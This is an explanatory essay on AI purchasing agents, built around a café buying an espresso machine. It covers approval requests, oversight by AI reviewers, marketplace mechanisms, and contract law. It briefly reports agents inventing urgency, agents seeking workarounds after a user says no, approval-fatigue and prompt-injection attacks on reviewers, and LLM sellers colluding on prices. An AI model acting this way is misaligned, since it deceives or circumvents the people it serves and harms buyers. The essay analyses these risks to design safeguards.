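The owner may have other agents working for her, perhaps one ordering milk and another replacing cups, and they all send their questions to the same phone. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this situation mathematically in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* Each agent needs one missing fact to finish its task. In each period it can search existing records for it, do other work that doesn't depend on it, or send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent can keep searching while it waits and withdraw its question if it finds the answer. The aim is to minimise the total burden of delays, searches, interruptions and demands on the person's time.

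An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask its owner earlier than an idle agent would. It can keep working while it waits for the answer, whereas searching the records would take time away from that work. An idle agent may as well search the records first. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of whether it wastes its owner's time.

An agent also cannot rank its own question without knowing about the others. Suppose the espresso machine's agent has an urgent question about the café's wiring, and there is a 75% chance that the answer is in the café's paperwork. The milk agent's question is less urgent, but there is only a 10% chance that its answer is in the records. With figures like these, the owner should answer the wiring question first. If the cup agent then asks which colour she likes, which is not in any record, she should switch to the milk question, because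 the espresso machine's agent will probably find its answer in the meantime and leave her free to answer the cup agent.

Finding the best plan exactly takes too long when there are many tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore solve the problem exactly for each task and each pair of tasks, then add up the results. For every pair, they calculate an attention price:

attention price = cost of both tasks sharing one person − cost of each task with its own person

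Suppose neither agent can find its answer or do other work, and the person is available half the time. Each period of delay costs 4 for the first task and 1 for the second. The person should answer the first task's question first. The second task then waits two extra periods on average, at a cost of 1 each, so the attention price is 2. In each period, the policy chooses the combination of searches, work and questions that minimizes immediate cost plus estimated future cost, including these prices.

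In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy cost an average of only 0.07% more than the best possible plan. It cost 18% less than always asking, 29% less than searching once and then asking, and 31% less than asking in random order. Most of this gain came from planning each agent's questions sensibly, since a policy that did so but ignored the competition for attention cost only about 1% more. That difference grew to 12% with 48 tasks, so central coordination would matter much more to a large purchasing department than to a café with three agents.

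The model assumes that every human answer is correct, so it does not account for mistakes caused by fatigue. It also covers only requests for missing facts, not requests for approval. An agent may find missing wiring details in old paperwork, but it needs a person's approval to spend $4,300 when its limit is $4,000.

### What the request should contain

Even an attentive person can give the wrong answer to an approval request that leaves out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents damaged or mishandled files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request had given the user too little information. Typically, it showed the command the agent wanted to run but not what the command would do to the files. A request to "accept offer 2"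 has the same fault because it doesn't show the owner what she would be buying.

IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that requests should show whether the user could undo the action. For a negotiation, the owner also needs to know her alternatives, what nobody has verified, how long she has, and what will happen if she doesn't reply.

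In the café's case, the agent needs to ask about the wiring, and the dealer's agent has since proposed the bundle with the grinder. One message can cover both:

| Part | Message to the owner |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which of these should the agent buy: A, B or neither? |
| Offer A | The espresso machine alone for $3,700. Delivery would add up to $150. |
| Offer B | The machine and a grinder for $4,300. This is $300 over your limit, before delivery. |
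| Neither | Two similar machines are for sale elsewhere, at $3,650 and $3,850. |
| Needed for A or B | Does the café have a free 240-volt, 30-amp circuit? The machine won't run without one. |
| Not verified | The dealer's agent says a technician replaced the boiler seals in March. It has not sent the invoice. The grinder's age is unknown. |
| If it is a mistake | The draft terms allow returns for 14 days. Sending the machine back would cost about $400. |
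| Deadline | Your own deadline is Friday at closing time. The dealer's agent wrote: "Another buyer is coming at three o'clock." Nothing confirms this. |
| If you don't reply | The agent will buy nothing from this dealer and will keep looking until Friday. |

The message has no "approve" button. To answer it, the owner has to choose an offer and think about her wiring, which makes an automatic yes harder. She can also change the terms, for example by replying "A, but only with the invoice". According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents similarly lets a person change the details of an action before it goes ahead.

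The message leaves out the agent's recommendation. Including it would save the owner some time but leave the agent with most of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. The message also leaves out a confidence score, although IMDA suggests including one. An overconfident "90% sure" could make the owner less careful, and she learns more from knowing that the invoice is missing.

The dealer's deadline appears in the dealer's own words because agents sometimes invented urgency in the tests by Pan and colleagues. Software should copy those words from the negotiation record, since the agent could misquote them.

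Her answer also has to be clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a user denies permission. If the owner rejects the grinder because it costs too much, the agent might ask the dealer to sell it separately next week. She would have to say "no grinder from anyone" to rule that out, because "not at this price" still allows it.

### If nobody replies

The café's mandate says the agent should let an offer lapse if the owner doesn't answer. IMDA similarly advises companies to deny an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. The café's agent could also pay the dealer to hold the machine, or accept the offer on its own if the offer falls within certain limits.

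To compare these, suppose a hold costs $10 and gives the owner a 70% chance of replying in time. If she replies, she reviews the deal carefully, and if she doesn't, the agent declines. The expected gains are:

| Agent's confidence | Decline | Pay for a hold | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0 | $102 | $20 |
| 80% | $0 | $144 | $160 |
| 95% | $0 | $176 | $265 |

At 80% confidence, the hold becomes the best choice if the owner's chance of replying rises above 77%. A deposit works much like the holding fee, except that the café should get it back if the owner says no. The written terms must include this refund, and escrow would be safer than paying the dealer directly.

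Declining looks poor in the table partly because the table counts only this machine. If an equally good one is for sale elsewhere, the café loses little by letting this one go. Accepting also looks better than it should, because the dealer's agent may learn that no reply counts as approval. It could then send its worst terms at eight in the morning, when the owner is busy serving commuters, and fewer than 80% of the deals that reached the deadline would be right.

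An owner should therefore let her agent proceed without her only on deals she can easily undo. If the dealer offered cheap returns, so that a mistake cost $100 instead of $400, accepting at 60% confidence would gain $140 on average, more than the hold would. For a deal that allows no returns, she should keep the default of declining.

### The pause as a bargaining move

Having to ask the owner can also help the agent get a better price. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that having less freedom can strengthen a negotiator if the other side can see the restriction. A diplomat who needs a parliament's consent, for example, can refuse a concession more convincingly than one who could grant it on the spot.

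Suppose the café's agent can agree to pay up to $3,700 but needs the owner's approval for anything higher. The dealer, whose minimum is $3,400, could take $3,700 now and gain $300, or insist on $3,850 and gain $450 if the owner approves. If her refusal would end the deal, the dealer should take the lower price when it thinks the chance of approval is below 300/450, or about 67%.

The tactic fails if the dealer expects the owner to agree. If she approves 97% of requests, the dealer can insist on $3,850 and wait, so her agent has no bargaining strength. Careful review therefore helps her agent negotiate, even when it leads to the same purchase.

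The restriction should also be real. Under the café's current mandate, the agent can accept up to $4,000 on its own, so it would be lying if it said it needed permission to accept $3,850. The owner could lower that limit to $3,700 and have the agent show the dealer a signed record of it. The record wouldn't reveal her true reservation price, but the lower limit would mean she had to answer more questions.

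A pause can give information away, however. If the agent refuses $4,100 at once but stops to consult the owner about $3,850, the dealer learns that she would probably accept $3,850. The agent could hide this by waiting just as long before it answers any offer above $3,700, including those it will refuse. But each wait gives other buyers more time to buy the machine.

The dealer's agent can also use the pause to pressure the owner. False urgency had no measurable effect on the agents in Liu's tests, but "another buyer at three o'clock" may persuade the owner to skip the invoice. The dealer's agent could also keep changing the offer, adding a grinder, then a service plan, then a lease. Each change falls outside the mandate, so she gets another request, and eventually she may approve one just to stop the messages. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*,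 researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to cause approval fatigue, as well as harmless-looking summaries that exploit people's trust in automation. It's unclear how often sellers will try either tactic.

Limiting each seller to one open question would prevent most flooding. While the owner considers the grinder, the café's agent can tell the dealer's agent that it will pass on one final version of the offer when she replies. Fixed code should enforce this limit, as it does the wallet's spending limit.

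### Asking another AI first

A supervising AI might be able to replace a busy owner, since it doesn't get tired and can reply in seconds. Anthropic tried something like this in a small shop in its office, run by an AI agent called Claudius. The shop had lost money, partly because Claudius gave away goods and discounts too readily. In the second phase, described in *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions.

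Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash, the manager, approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it denied. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount would have given up only part. The manager also saw nothing wrong with a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic concluded that the business may have become profitable despite its manager.

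The two agents used the same underlying model, and Anthropic says they shared many of the same blind spots. Shared blind spots matter more than the supervisor's general ability. In the formula for reviewer error, *d* is the share of the agent's mistakes that the reviewer catches. If a supervisor misses the same things as the agent, *d* is close to zero, however well the supervisor does on other tests. The owner could use a different model, but that may not be enough, since Kaddour and colleagues found that models from three companies often made the same wrong prediction.

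Project Vend shows that adding a second agent with the title of manager doesn't guarantee independent judgment, but it can't show how well AI supervisors work in general. It was one shop, and Anthropic also changed the model, the instructions and the tools during the experiment, so nobody can say how much of the improvement or the harm came from the manager. Some of the customers may have deserved their refunds, so the approval rate isn't an error rate. The models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, are also old now.

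An AI reviewer with a narrower task has done much better. In Anthropic's test with the dangerous commands, an automated check blocked 89% of them, while the human testers blocked 13.6%. The check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, which is a clearer standard than "run the shop well". Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then tested the check with examples designed to get past it. Even after improvements, the check missed 7% of these examples. These were programming tasks, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

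The café could use an AI reviewer in the same limited way, for example to check whether a draft message hints at the budget or whether the dealer's written terms leave out the boiler seals. At ten cents a check, a reviewer that found only 10% of the agent's $400 mistakes would be worth running whenever the agent was less than 99.75% sure it was right, as long as the dealer waited. It still couldn't predict whether the owner would like the grinder, because she hasn't told either AI what she thinks of it.

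## Marketplace rules that limit what agents can do

The café's owner can improve her own agent and habits, but she can't control the dealer's agent. The company that runs the marketplace where the two agents trade has some control over both, because it can refuse to process any deal that doesn't follow its procedure. It might calculate the price itself, hold the money until the machine arrives, or halt trading when prices move too fast.

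### An arbiter that sets the price

An *arbiter* is a program with fixed rules that receives both sides' terms and decides whether there is a deal and at what price. Babak Hodjat, Cognizant's chief AI officer, built a demonstration for travel bookings, which he describes in Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026). He reports no trial with real traders, so the demonstration shows what the design looks like and not how well it works:

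1. The buyer's side records what it wants and the most it will pay. Nobody can change this record afterwards, and the seller never sees the limit.
2. The buyer's agents can ask sellers about their products, but any price they hear is only information.
3. The buyer's agent asks the arbiter to open a negotiation. Ordinary code on each seller's side submits a sealed bid with the lowest price that seller would accept. The seller's language model cannot choose the number.
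4. The arbiter returns either a binding offer or "no agreement".
5. The buyer approves one offer. The system then reserves the money, confirms that the product is available and issues a receipt.

The arbiter starts from an upper bound *U*, which is the buyer's limit or the catalogue price, whichever is lower. If the seller's minimum *S* is no higher than *U*, it picks the price *p* that maximises the product of the two sides' gains:

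(*U* − *p*)(*p* − *S*)

The derivative of this product is *U* + *S* − 2*p*, which is zero at the midpoint, *p* = (*U* + *S*)/2. Economists call this price the Nash bargaining solution, after John Nash. In Hodjat's example, a traveller would pay up to $1,000 for a package with a catalogue price of $1,050, and the seller would accept $910, so the arbiter sets the price at $955. If the traveller's limit were $900, there would be no deal because the seller's minimum would exceed it.

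If the espresso machine's catalogue price is $4,200, the café's $4,000 limit is the upper bound and the machine sells for $3,700. If the dealer had listed it at $3,800, it would sell for $3,600. The catalogue price therefore protects a buyer with a large budget, but it also gives the dealer a reason to list the machine for more than it expects to get.

The agents never discuss a binding price, so neither can reveal a budget, invent a concession or keep asking for discounts until the deal collapses. The café's half of the available gain is also slightly more than the 44% that GPT-5.4 captured by haggling in the tests by Liu, Chen and colleagues, but the café gets half only if both sides report their limits honestly.

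### Why splitting the difference invites misreporting

Suppose the dealer enters a minimum of $3,800 instead of $3,400. The arbiter sets the price at $3,900, and the dealer gains $500 instead of $300. The café can do the same by entering a limit of $3,600, which lowers the price to $3,500 if the dealer is honest. If both exaggerate, the dealer's stated minimum is $200 above the café's stated limit, so the arbiter reports no agreement and they lose a deal worth $600 in total. Keeping language models away from the numbers doesn't help, because the owners themselves have a reason to enter false ones.

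In 1983 the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out how far traders should exaggerate under this rule. Suppose each side knows only its own limit and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from $3,000 to $4,200. In one equilibrium, a buyer with limit *v* and a seller with minimum *c* report:

buyer's report = 1,100 + ⅔*v*

seller's report = 1,300 + ⅔*c*

The café reports about $3,767 and the dealer about $3,567, so they still trade, at about $3,667. But the buyer's report is at least as high as the seller's only when *v* − *c* is at least $300. If the dealer's true minimum were $3,750, the deal would be worth $250, but the arbiter would reject it.

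The arbiter could remove the reason to lie by announcing a fixed price, say $3,600, and asking both sides for a yes or no. Neither answer can change the price. But the rule prevents every deal in which both sides' limits are above $3,600 or both are below it.

| Rule | Worthwhile deals that go ahead | Possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, if everyone were honest | 100% | 100% |
| Midpoint, with the best exaggeration | 56% | 84% |
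| Fixed price of $3,600 | 50% | 75% |

Also in 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when limits are private and could overlap in this way, no voluntary system can complete every worthwhile deal without outside money. For evenly spread limits like these, the midpoint rule, even with exaggeration, achieves as much average gain as any such system could.

The marketplace could solve the problem with outside money. It would charge the café the dealer's reported minimum and pay the dealer the café's reported limit. Neither side's report would affect its own price, so each would do best to report honestly. The café would pay $3,400, the dealer would receive $4,000, and the marketplace would have to cover the $600 difference, which equals the entire gain from the trade.

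Competition between sellers is a cheaper remedy. Suppose a second dealer has a similar machine and honestly enters a minimum of $3,500, which produces an offer of $3,750. The first dealer wins the sale at $3,700 if it is honest but loses it if it claims $3,800. It could still exaggerate its minimum by almost $100 and win.

Cognizant acknowledges that the system has no safeguard against misreporting and that the final price can reveal private limits. The dealer can work out the café's limit by reversing the formula. If the dealer entered $3,400 and the final price was $3,700, the café's limit was 2 × 3,700 − 3,400, or $4,000.

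The midpoint rule is also based only on price, so it treats a machine with a year's warranty the same as one with none. Any change in what the buyer wants requires a new deal, so the owner would need one if she discovered late that she needs a different circuit. If the arbiter fails, everyone who depends on it stops trading. Hodjat expects that independent companies would have to run such arbiters and convince both sides that they are impartial.

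### Matching many buyers with many sellers

When several cafés want the same machine, a *matching mechanism* decides who gets it, rather than an arbiter for two parties. Participants submit rankings of possible partners, and a fixed procedure matches them. Hospitals and schools already use such procedures to place trainee doctors and pupils.

The best-known of these rules is *deferred acceptance*. Suppose three cafés want machines from three dealers at posted prices. The dealers care which café buys from them, perhaps because some cafés are closer to their workshops.

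| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café A | Dealer 1 | Dealer 2 | Dealer 3 |
| Café B | Dealer 1 | Dealer 3 | Dealer 2 |
| Café C | Dealer 2 | Dealer 1 | Dealer 3 |
| Dealer 1 | Café B | Café A | Café C |
| Dealer 2 | Café A | Café C | Café B |
| Dealer 3 | Café A | Café B | Café C |

Each café applies to its favourite dealer. Dealer 1 provisionally keeps B and rejects A, while Dealer 2 provisionally keeps C. Café A then applies to Dealer 2, which prefers A and drops C. Café C applies to Dealer 1, which prefers B, and ends up with Dealer 3. The result is *stable*, meaning no café and dealer would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Without stability, agents would have a reason to abandon their assigned deals and trade privately.

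Deferred acceptance is also *strategy-proof* for the side that applies, which means a café can never do better by lying about its ranking, though a dealer might.

In June 2026, Hoshino and colleagues tested whether such mechanisms work when language models submit the rankings. They compared several mechanisms with free negotiation in markets where each participant gets one partner, and presented the same kind of problem in three settings: a job market, high-school admissions and nursery places. The mechanisms generally produced more stable and more efficient results than negotiation.

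The models also reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments. People sometimes lie even when honesty is their best strategy, because they don't realise that it is or don't trust the procedure. In *top trading cycles*, each participant points to the holder of what it wants most, and everyone in a closed loop swaps. This procedure is strategy-proof, meaning that no one can gain by lying, but the models were sometimes no more honest under it than under a variant of deferred acceptance that isn't strategy-proof. A marketplace operator therefore has to test its rules with the models its customers use.

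An honest report is useful only if the agent knows its owner's preferences, and in Anthropic's book-swapping trial agents often got these wrong. An owner could also order her agent to lie. Dealers would have more to gain from this, because deferred acceptance doesn't protect against lying on their side.

### A mediator that traders can choose

If the café pays first, the dealer could keep both the money and the machine, and neither an arbiter nor a matching mechanism forces the dealer to deliver. A *mediator* is a third party that traders can let make a move for them, following a rule announced beforehand. Traders decide for each deal whether to use it.

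*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, July 2026) compared a mediator with other ways of preventing cheating. Eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, traded three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could make only one good, at a cost of 1 point per unit, and earned 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one unit of each of the other goods would earn 6 − 2 = 4 points. The agents were instructed to maximise their own points and told that they had no obligation to cooperate. An agent that received an offer could accept it, refuse it, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

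At the start, agents proposed designs for the mediator, specifying what it would do if both traders used it and if only one did. The mediator could carry out the trade as proposed, split the difference or cancel. The agents then voted, and the winning design applied throughout. In each round, they chose which trades to hand over to the mediator, at no charge. Once both sides had handed over a trade, neither could cheat. If the design cancels a trade when only one side uses the mediator, the worst that can happen to an honest agent that always uses it is a missed deal.

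After round 50, the researchers added four agents programmed always to cheat. They added four more after round 100 and eight after round 150, which brought cheats to 47% of the market. The table shows the points an average honest agent earned over the whole run.

| Rule added to free communication | How it worked | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Carried out trades that both sides handed over | 1,556 |
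| Choice of partners | Agents cut links with cheats and asked for new ones | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Software warned, fined and then suspended offenders | 1,288 |
| None | Agents only exchanged messages | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Agents signed terms with a penalty of 6 points for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone saw a trust score for every agent | 1,105 |
| Complaints | An adjudicator fined agents it found guilty | 852 |
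| Private punishment | An agent could spend 1 point to take 3 from another | 685 |

Agents used the mediator for 57.8% of trades, and no agent cheated in the rest. Ng and Shen suggest that having the mediator available discouraged cheating even in trades that didn't use it. Four of the seven mechanisms did worse than talk alone. Contracts did poorly because agents often refused to sign them and broke 21.3% of those that came due. Private punishment failed because each agent preferred to leave the punishing to others.

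The researchers then replaced the programmed cheats with language-model agents and tested six versions of the agents' instructions. Under the most damaging version, the agents spread suspicions that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best rates for someone else, and flooded honest agents with tempting offers. This reduced honest agents' earnings by 13.3%, but the market kept working.

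All these comparisons have a serious weakness, because Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, with one model. The first set of hostile instructions raised honest agents' earnings by 14%, which Ng and Shen attribute to the extra trading. If the increase was partly due to chance, then chance can change the total by as much as their strongest attack did. The mediator's 29% lead over talk alone is larger, but the ranking of the middle four or five mechanisms could easily change in a second run.

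The simulated mediator could also move the goods itself, through software, which no real company can do. A marketplace can't make a van deliver an espresso machine to the café, and the closest it can come is holding the money.

### Escrow, bonds and dispute panels

In escrow, the café would send $3,700 to a third party, which would pay the dealer only when the machine arrived as described. This stops the dealer from taking the money and sending nothing. It also protects an honest dealer, which can see that the money exists before it sends the machine.

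The dealer and the café may still disagree about whether the machine is as described. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues propose a procedure for this, which they did not test:

1. Before starting, whoever performs the task also puts a bond of its own into escrow.
2. When it reports that the task is complete, the system assumes success unless the customer objects within a set period.
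3. A customer who objects has to post a matching bond.
4. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and the contract releases or forfeits the money accordingly.

The matching bond discourages false complaints, but it discourages some true ones too. Suppose the café finds a crack that costs $1,000 to repair, both bonds are $1,000, and the loser forfeits its bond to the winner. If π is the chance that the panel sides with the café, objecting pays when:

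1,000π > 1,000(1 − π), or π > 50%

A café with a 40% chance of winning would not object, even if the boiler was cracked when it left the workshop. If the café had to post only $200, objecting would be worthwhile with a chance above about 17%, but the dealer would face more weak complaints. A café that has just spent its savings on the machine may not have $1,000 to post. The complaints system in Ng and Shen's simulation had a similar flaw. A successful complaint gained 2 points after the filing fee and a rejected one lost 3, so an agent had to be at least 60% sure of winning for a complaint to be worthwhile, and few cheats faced one.

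The panel is also a weak point. One way to run it is to ask several agents for a verdict and reward those that agree with the majority. That works if the truth is the easiest thing to agree on, but panel members that run on the same model might agree on the same mistake. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a dishonest supplier could use prompt injection against AI reviewers, for example by hiding a command in the technician's invoice.

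Bonds can also cover the cost of replacing a supplier that drops out. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when an agent abandons a task and the market auctions it again, that agent might have to pay the difference in price. If the freight agent gave up a $150 delivery and its replacement charged $190, the freight agent would owe $40.

The exchange OKX has built some of these rules into its agent marketplace, which it launched in beta. According to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), agents can list services at set prices, or post work and pay when they receive the results. Complex jobs use escrow, while standard services charge per call and are paid immediately. This division makes sense because escrow and a dispute period would cost more than many small requests are worth. Castro (2026), in *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers*,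 reports that 50 early providers had tried the marketplace in a closed test.

It's unclear how much of the protection worked at launch. OKX's earlier announcement of the payment standard behind its agent services, *Agents can now do real business, not just make payments*, listed escrow and dispute resolution as "coming soon". A café's agent would need to check that both are running before relying on them.

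### How an agent can game its reputation

On OKX's marketplace, each agent has one lasting identity, and its reputation grows with every job, from tiny ones paid instantly to large projects paid through escrow. The Block quotes OKX's claim that this single record sets its marketplace apart from platforms that keep different kinds of work in separate systems. A single record also makes it easier for an agent to earn trust on small jobs and then abuse it on a large one.

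The scoring rule in Ng and Shen's simulation is simple enough to show how. Every agent started with a score of 1, and after each trade the software calculated:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × result

The result was 1 for an honest trade and 0 for cheating. Suppose a dealer cheats on every tenth sale. Its score falls by about a tenth each time and then recovers, so over many cycles it moves between about 0.85 and 0.94, which looks respectable. If the nine honest sales are $25 boxes of filters and the tenth is a $3,700 espresso machine, only about 6% of its customers' money went to honest sales. A score weighted by sale value would reflect this.

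The starting score also matters, because if newcomers begin at 1, a dealer with a ruined record can return under a new name and look perfect. The cheats that Ng and Shen added halfway through would also have arrived with perfect scores, although agents could see how many trades each had completed. This can't fully explain why reputation did worse than talk alone, because reputation was already behind in the first 50 rounds, before the cheats arrived. Starting newcomers at zero would stop dealers from escaping a bad record by changing names, but it would make it hard for an honest new dealer to get its first customer.

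An agent can also damage a rival's reputation or inflate its own. Tomašev and colleagues list false reports of failure, which customers make to drive a competitor out of the market, and *Sybil attacks*, in which one operator creates many identities that appear unrelated. A hundred such identities could buy filters from one another and leave excellent reviews. The payments would circulate among them, much as they did within the closed groups that Ling, Zhou and colleagues found among x402 payments.

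Authority that grows with an agent's record, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, also needs a ceiling. To make cheating unprofitable, a marketplace could let a seller handle money in advance only up to a limit:

money in advance < bond + future profit the seller would lose

If the dealer has posted a $1,000 bond and expects $475 in future profit from its customers, the limit is $1,475, and escrow should hold the other $2,225 of the café's $3,700 until the machine arrives. If the dealer could rejoin under a new name and keep its customers, it would lose only the bond, so the limit should fall to $1,000.

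Another proposal is an automatic "circuit breaker" for individual agents. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious, the system cancels its permissions and those of every agent below it in the delegation chain. This could stop a hijacked agent within seconds. But a rival could use many false identities to trigger the breaker against an honest agent, so the trigger should depend on evidence that is hard to fake, such as lost disputes.

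### Keeping trouble inside the market

Even when no agent cheats, agents may react to one another so quickly that prices collapse or orders pile up before anyone notices. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) discuss how to keep such a failure from spreading. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets where AI agents trade. Such an economy may arise by accident or by design, and its boundary with the human economy may be more or less *permeable*, meaning that events on one side affect the other. They expect that, without intervention, a large and very permeable sandbox economy will arise by accident.

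A separate currency for agents could make the boundary less permeable. Suppose the café's freight agent is bidding against others for a loading slot at the dealer's warehouse. The owner converts $20 into agent credits, the agents bid with those, and a controlled exchange turns leftover credits back into dollars. If a bidding frenzy makes the credits worthless, the café loses at most $20. People could oversee large conversions, so that a crash doesn't drain bank accounts before anyone can react.

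The same currency could make bargaining fairer. *Virtual Agent Economies* builds on an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which everyone receives an equal sum and bids for shared resources until nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own. Each café would start with the same number of credits for loading slots, however rich it was. But a better agent might still bid more cleverly, and people without agents would need another way to take part.

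A sealed market would be useless to the café, because it couldn't buy a real machine there. The $3,700 payment has to cross the market's boundary, and so does the risk that comes with it. No single company controls how permeable that boundary is. One marketplace might limit withdrawals, but traders who find this inconvenient can move to another that doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues see this as a collective action problem and offer no easy way around it.

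They also expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which agents bargain ever faster because speed brings better deals. Stock traders compete on speed in a similar way, and in 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval and process them together, so that arriving a fraction of a second earlier gives no advantage. An equipment marketplace could collect offers until noon each day and then show them in random order, which would also reduce the effect of shopping agents' preference for first offers.

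### What securities markets learned

Stock exchanges have had automated traders for decades and offer two kinds of precedent. One is the *pre-trade control*, which checks an order before it reaches the market. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, even when the orders come from a customer's software.

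Incomplete checks cost Knight Capital, then one of the largest US stock traders, over $460 million in August 2012. Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers, and the new orders accidentally switched on an old function that was still on the eighth. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the company, the system was handling 212 customer orders but kept sending orders after it had filled them, making more than four million trades in about 45 minutes.

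The faulty trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any automatic control, a lapse that is especially relevant to agents. The SEC also found that Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving its system with the orders that had come in. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

For a marketplace of AI agents, the equivalent rule would apply to the company that connects an agent to the market. Before passing on a purchase, the company would check the buyer's total commitments and compare the number of purchases with the number of requests. If a fault made the café's agent order the same machine 50 times, the check would allow the first order and block the other 49. It would miss any problem that nobody had thought to measure.

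The second precedent is the market-wide *circuit breaker*. US stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, pause again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The pause gives people time to find out whether the fall has a real cause. An equipment marketplace could pause sales of espresso machines if their typical price moved 20% in ten minutes. For markets where agents hand tasks to one another, Tomašev and colleagues suggest milder limits, such as waiting periods before a task can go back to auction and rising fees for agents that keep passing it on.

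A badly chosen trigger can make a panic worse. China introduced a circuit breaker for shares on January 4, 2016. It halted trading on two of the first four days, and the regulator then suspended it, blaming a "magnet effect" in which investors rushed to sell before the next halt. AI agents that know the trigger could do this much faster. A pause also affects traders who did nothing wrong, including a café whose mandate expires on Friday afternoon.

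### When every agent obeys and buyers still lose

These controls might not stop sellers' agents from keeping prices high together. Suppose two dealers each have several machines and would accept $3,400 for any of them. If they compete for each customer, the price should fall towards $3,400. But their agents might settle at $3,900 without exchanging a message or breaking an instruction. The café's agent would then still be buying within its $4,000 limit, and every signature would be valid.

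The agents only need to learn that price cuts don't pay. At $3,900, each sale earns $500, and if the dealers share customers equally, each earns $250 per customer on average. A dealer that cuts its price to $3,890 wins the next customer and earns $490. Its rival then responds, and competition brings both dealers' profits close to zero. Let *m* be the chance, after each customer, that another one comes. Keeping the price high is better when:

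250 / (1 − *m*) > 490, or *m* > 49%

Faster agents make this worse. If the rival's agent matches a price cut before the next customer arrives, the dealer that made the cut gains nothing from it. This can remove a dealer's reason to cut prices, even though faster agents should help buyers find bargains.

Language models learn to coordinate this way in simulations. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues had sellers' agents choose how much to put on the market, where selling less raises the price. They ran each of three conditions 90 times. Without any rules, severe collusion appeared in half the runs. Adding a written ban to the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. When software monitored the market and could penalise signs of coordination, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

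Ng and Shen adapted their regulator from this design, though they used it against cheating. The regulator gave a warning, then up to three increasing fines, then a three-round suspension. Honest agents earned less than they did with the mediator, but their earnings were more equal than under any other mechanism. Such a regulator needs a threshold, and agents can stay just below it. One of the triggers Ng and Shen used was cheating in more than 40% of recent trades, so an agent that cheated different partners in two trades out of five would not have set it off.

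Collusion is harder to recognise than a missing delivery. Two dealers may both charge $3,900 because their costs rose, or because their agents run on the same model and made the same estimate of the going rate. The regulator would have to look at how the dealers respond to each other, for example whether both prices stay high when one dealer has too much stock and ought to cut its price. If the regulator acts on high prices alone, it will punish dealers who did nothing wrong.

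A marketplace can also make it harder for sellers to coordinate. With sealed bids, a dealer's agent can't respond at once to a rival's price cut because it can't see it. The arbiter's design has this advantage, although dealers may still guess that a rival has cut prices from the sales they lose. Publishing every price helps buyers compare offers but also helps sellers watch one another.

The café's owner has almost no way to detect the problem, because all the offers she receives are equally high. The marketplace can see every price, but it may have little incentive to investigate because it earns more when prices are higher. A 5% commission would bring in $195 on a machine sold for $3,900 and $175 on one sold for $3,500.

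## Who is bound by the deal and who bears the loss

A marketplace can hold the money or halt a sale, but if the café and the dealer still disagree afterwards, contract law decides who owes what. The body that drafts uniform laws for US states settled in 1999 that two programs can make a binding contract, and a United Nations commission has since written a model law with AI systems in mind. Anthropic therefore overstated the gap when it wrote, in its April 2026 account of the office market, that the legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". The law is still unclear on what counts as an agent's authority or knowledge, and on when the company that supplied the agent has to pay for its mistakes.

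### How two programs make a contract

Suppose the café and the dealer are both in Arizona, which has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). The District of Columbia and every other state except New York have also enacted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. New York has its own statute. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts that programs make, as long as the programs' actions are legally attributable to the person to be bound.

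Under section 14 of UETA, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. According to the official comments, the intention to make the deal comes from how people program and use the machine. A sale at $3,700 is therefore valid even if the café's owner was serving customers at the time.

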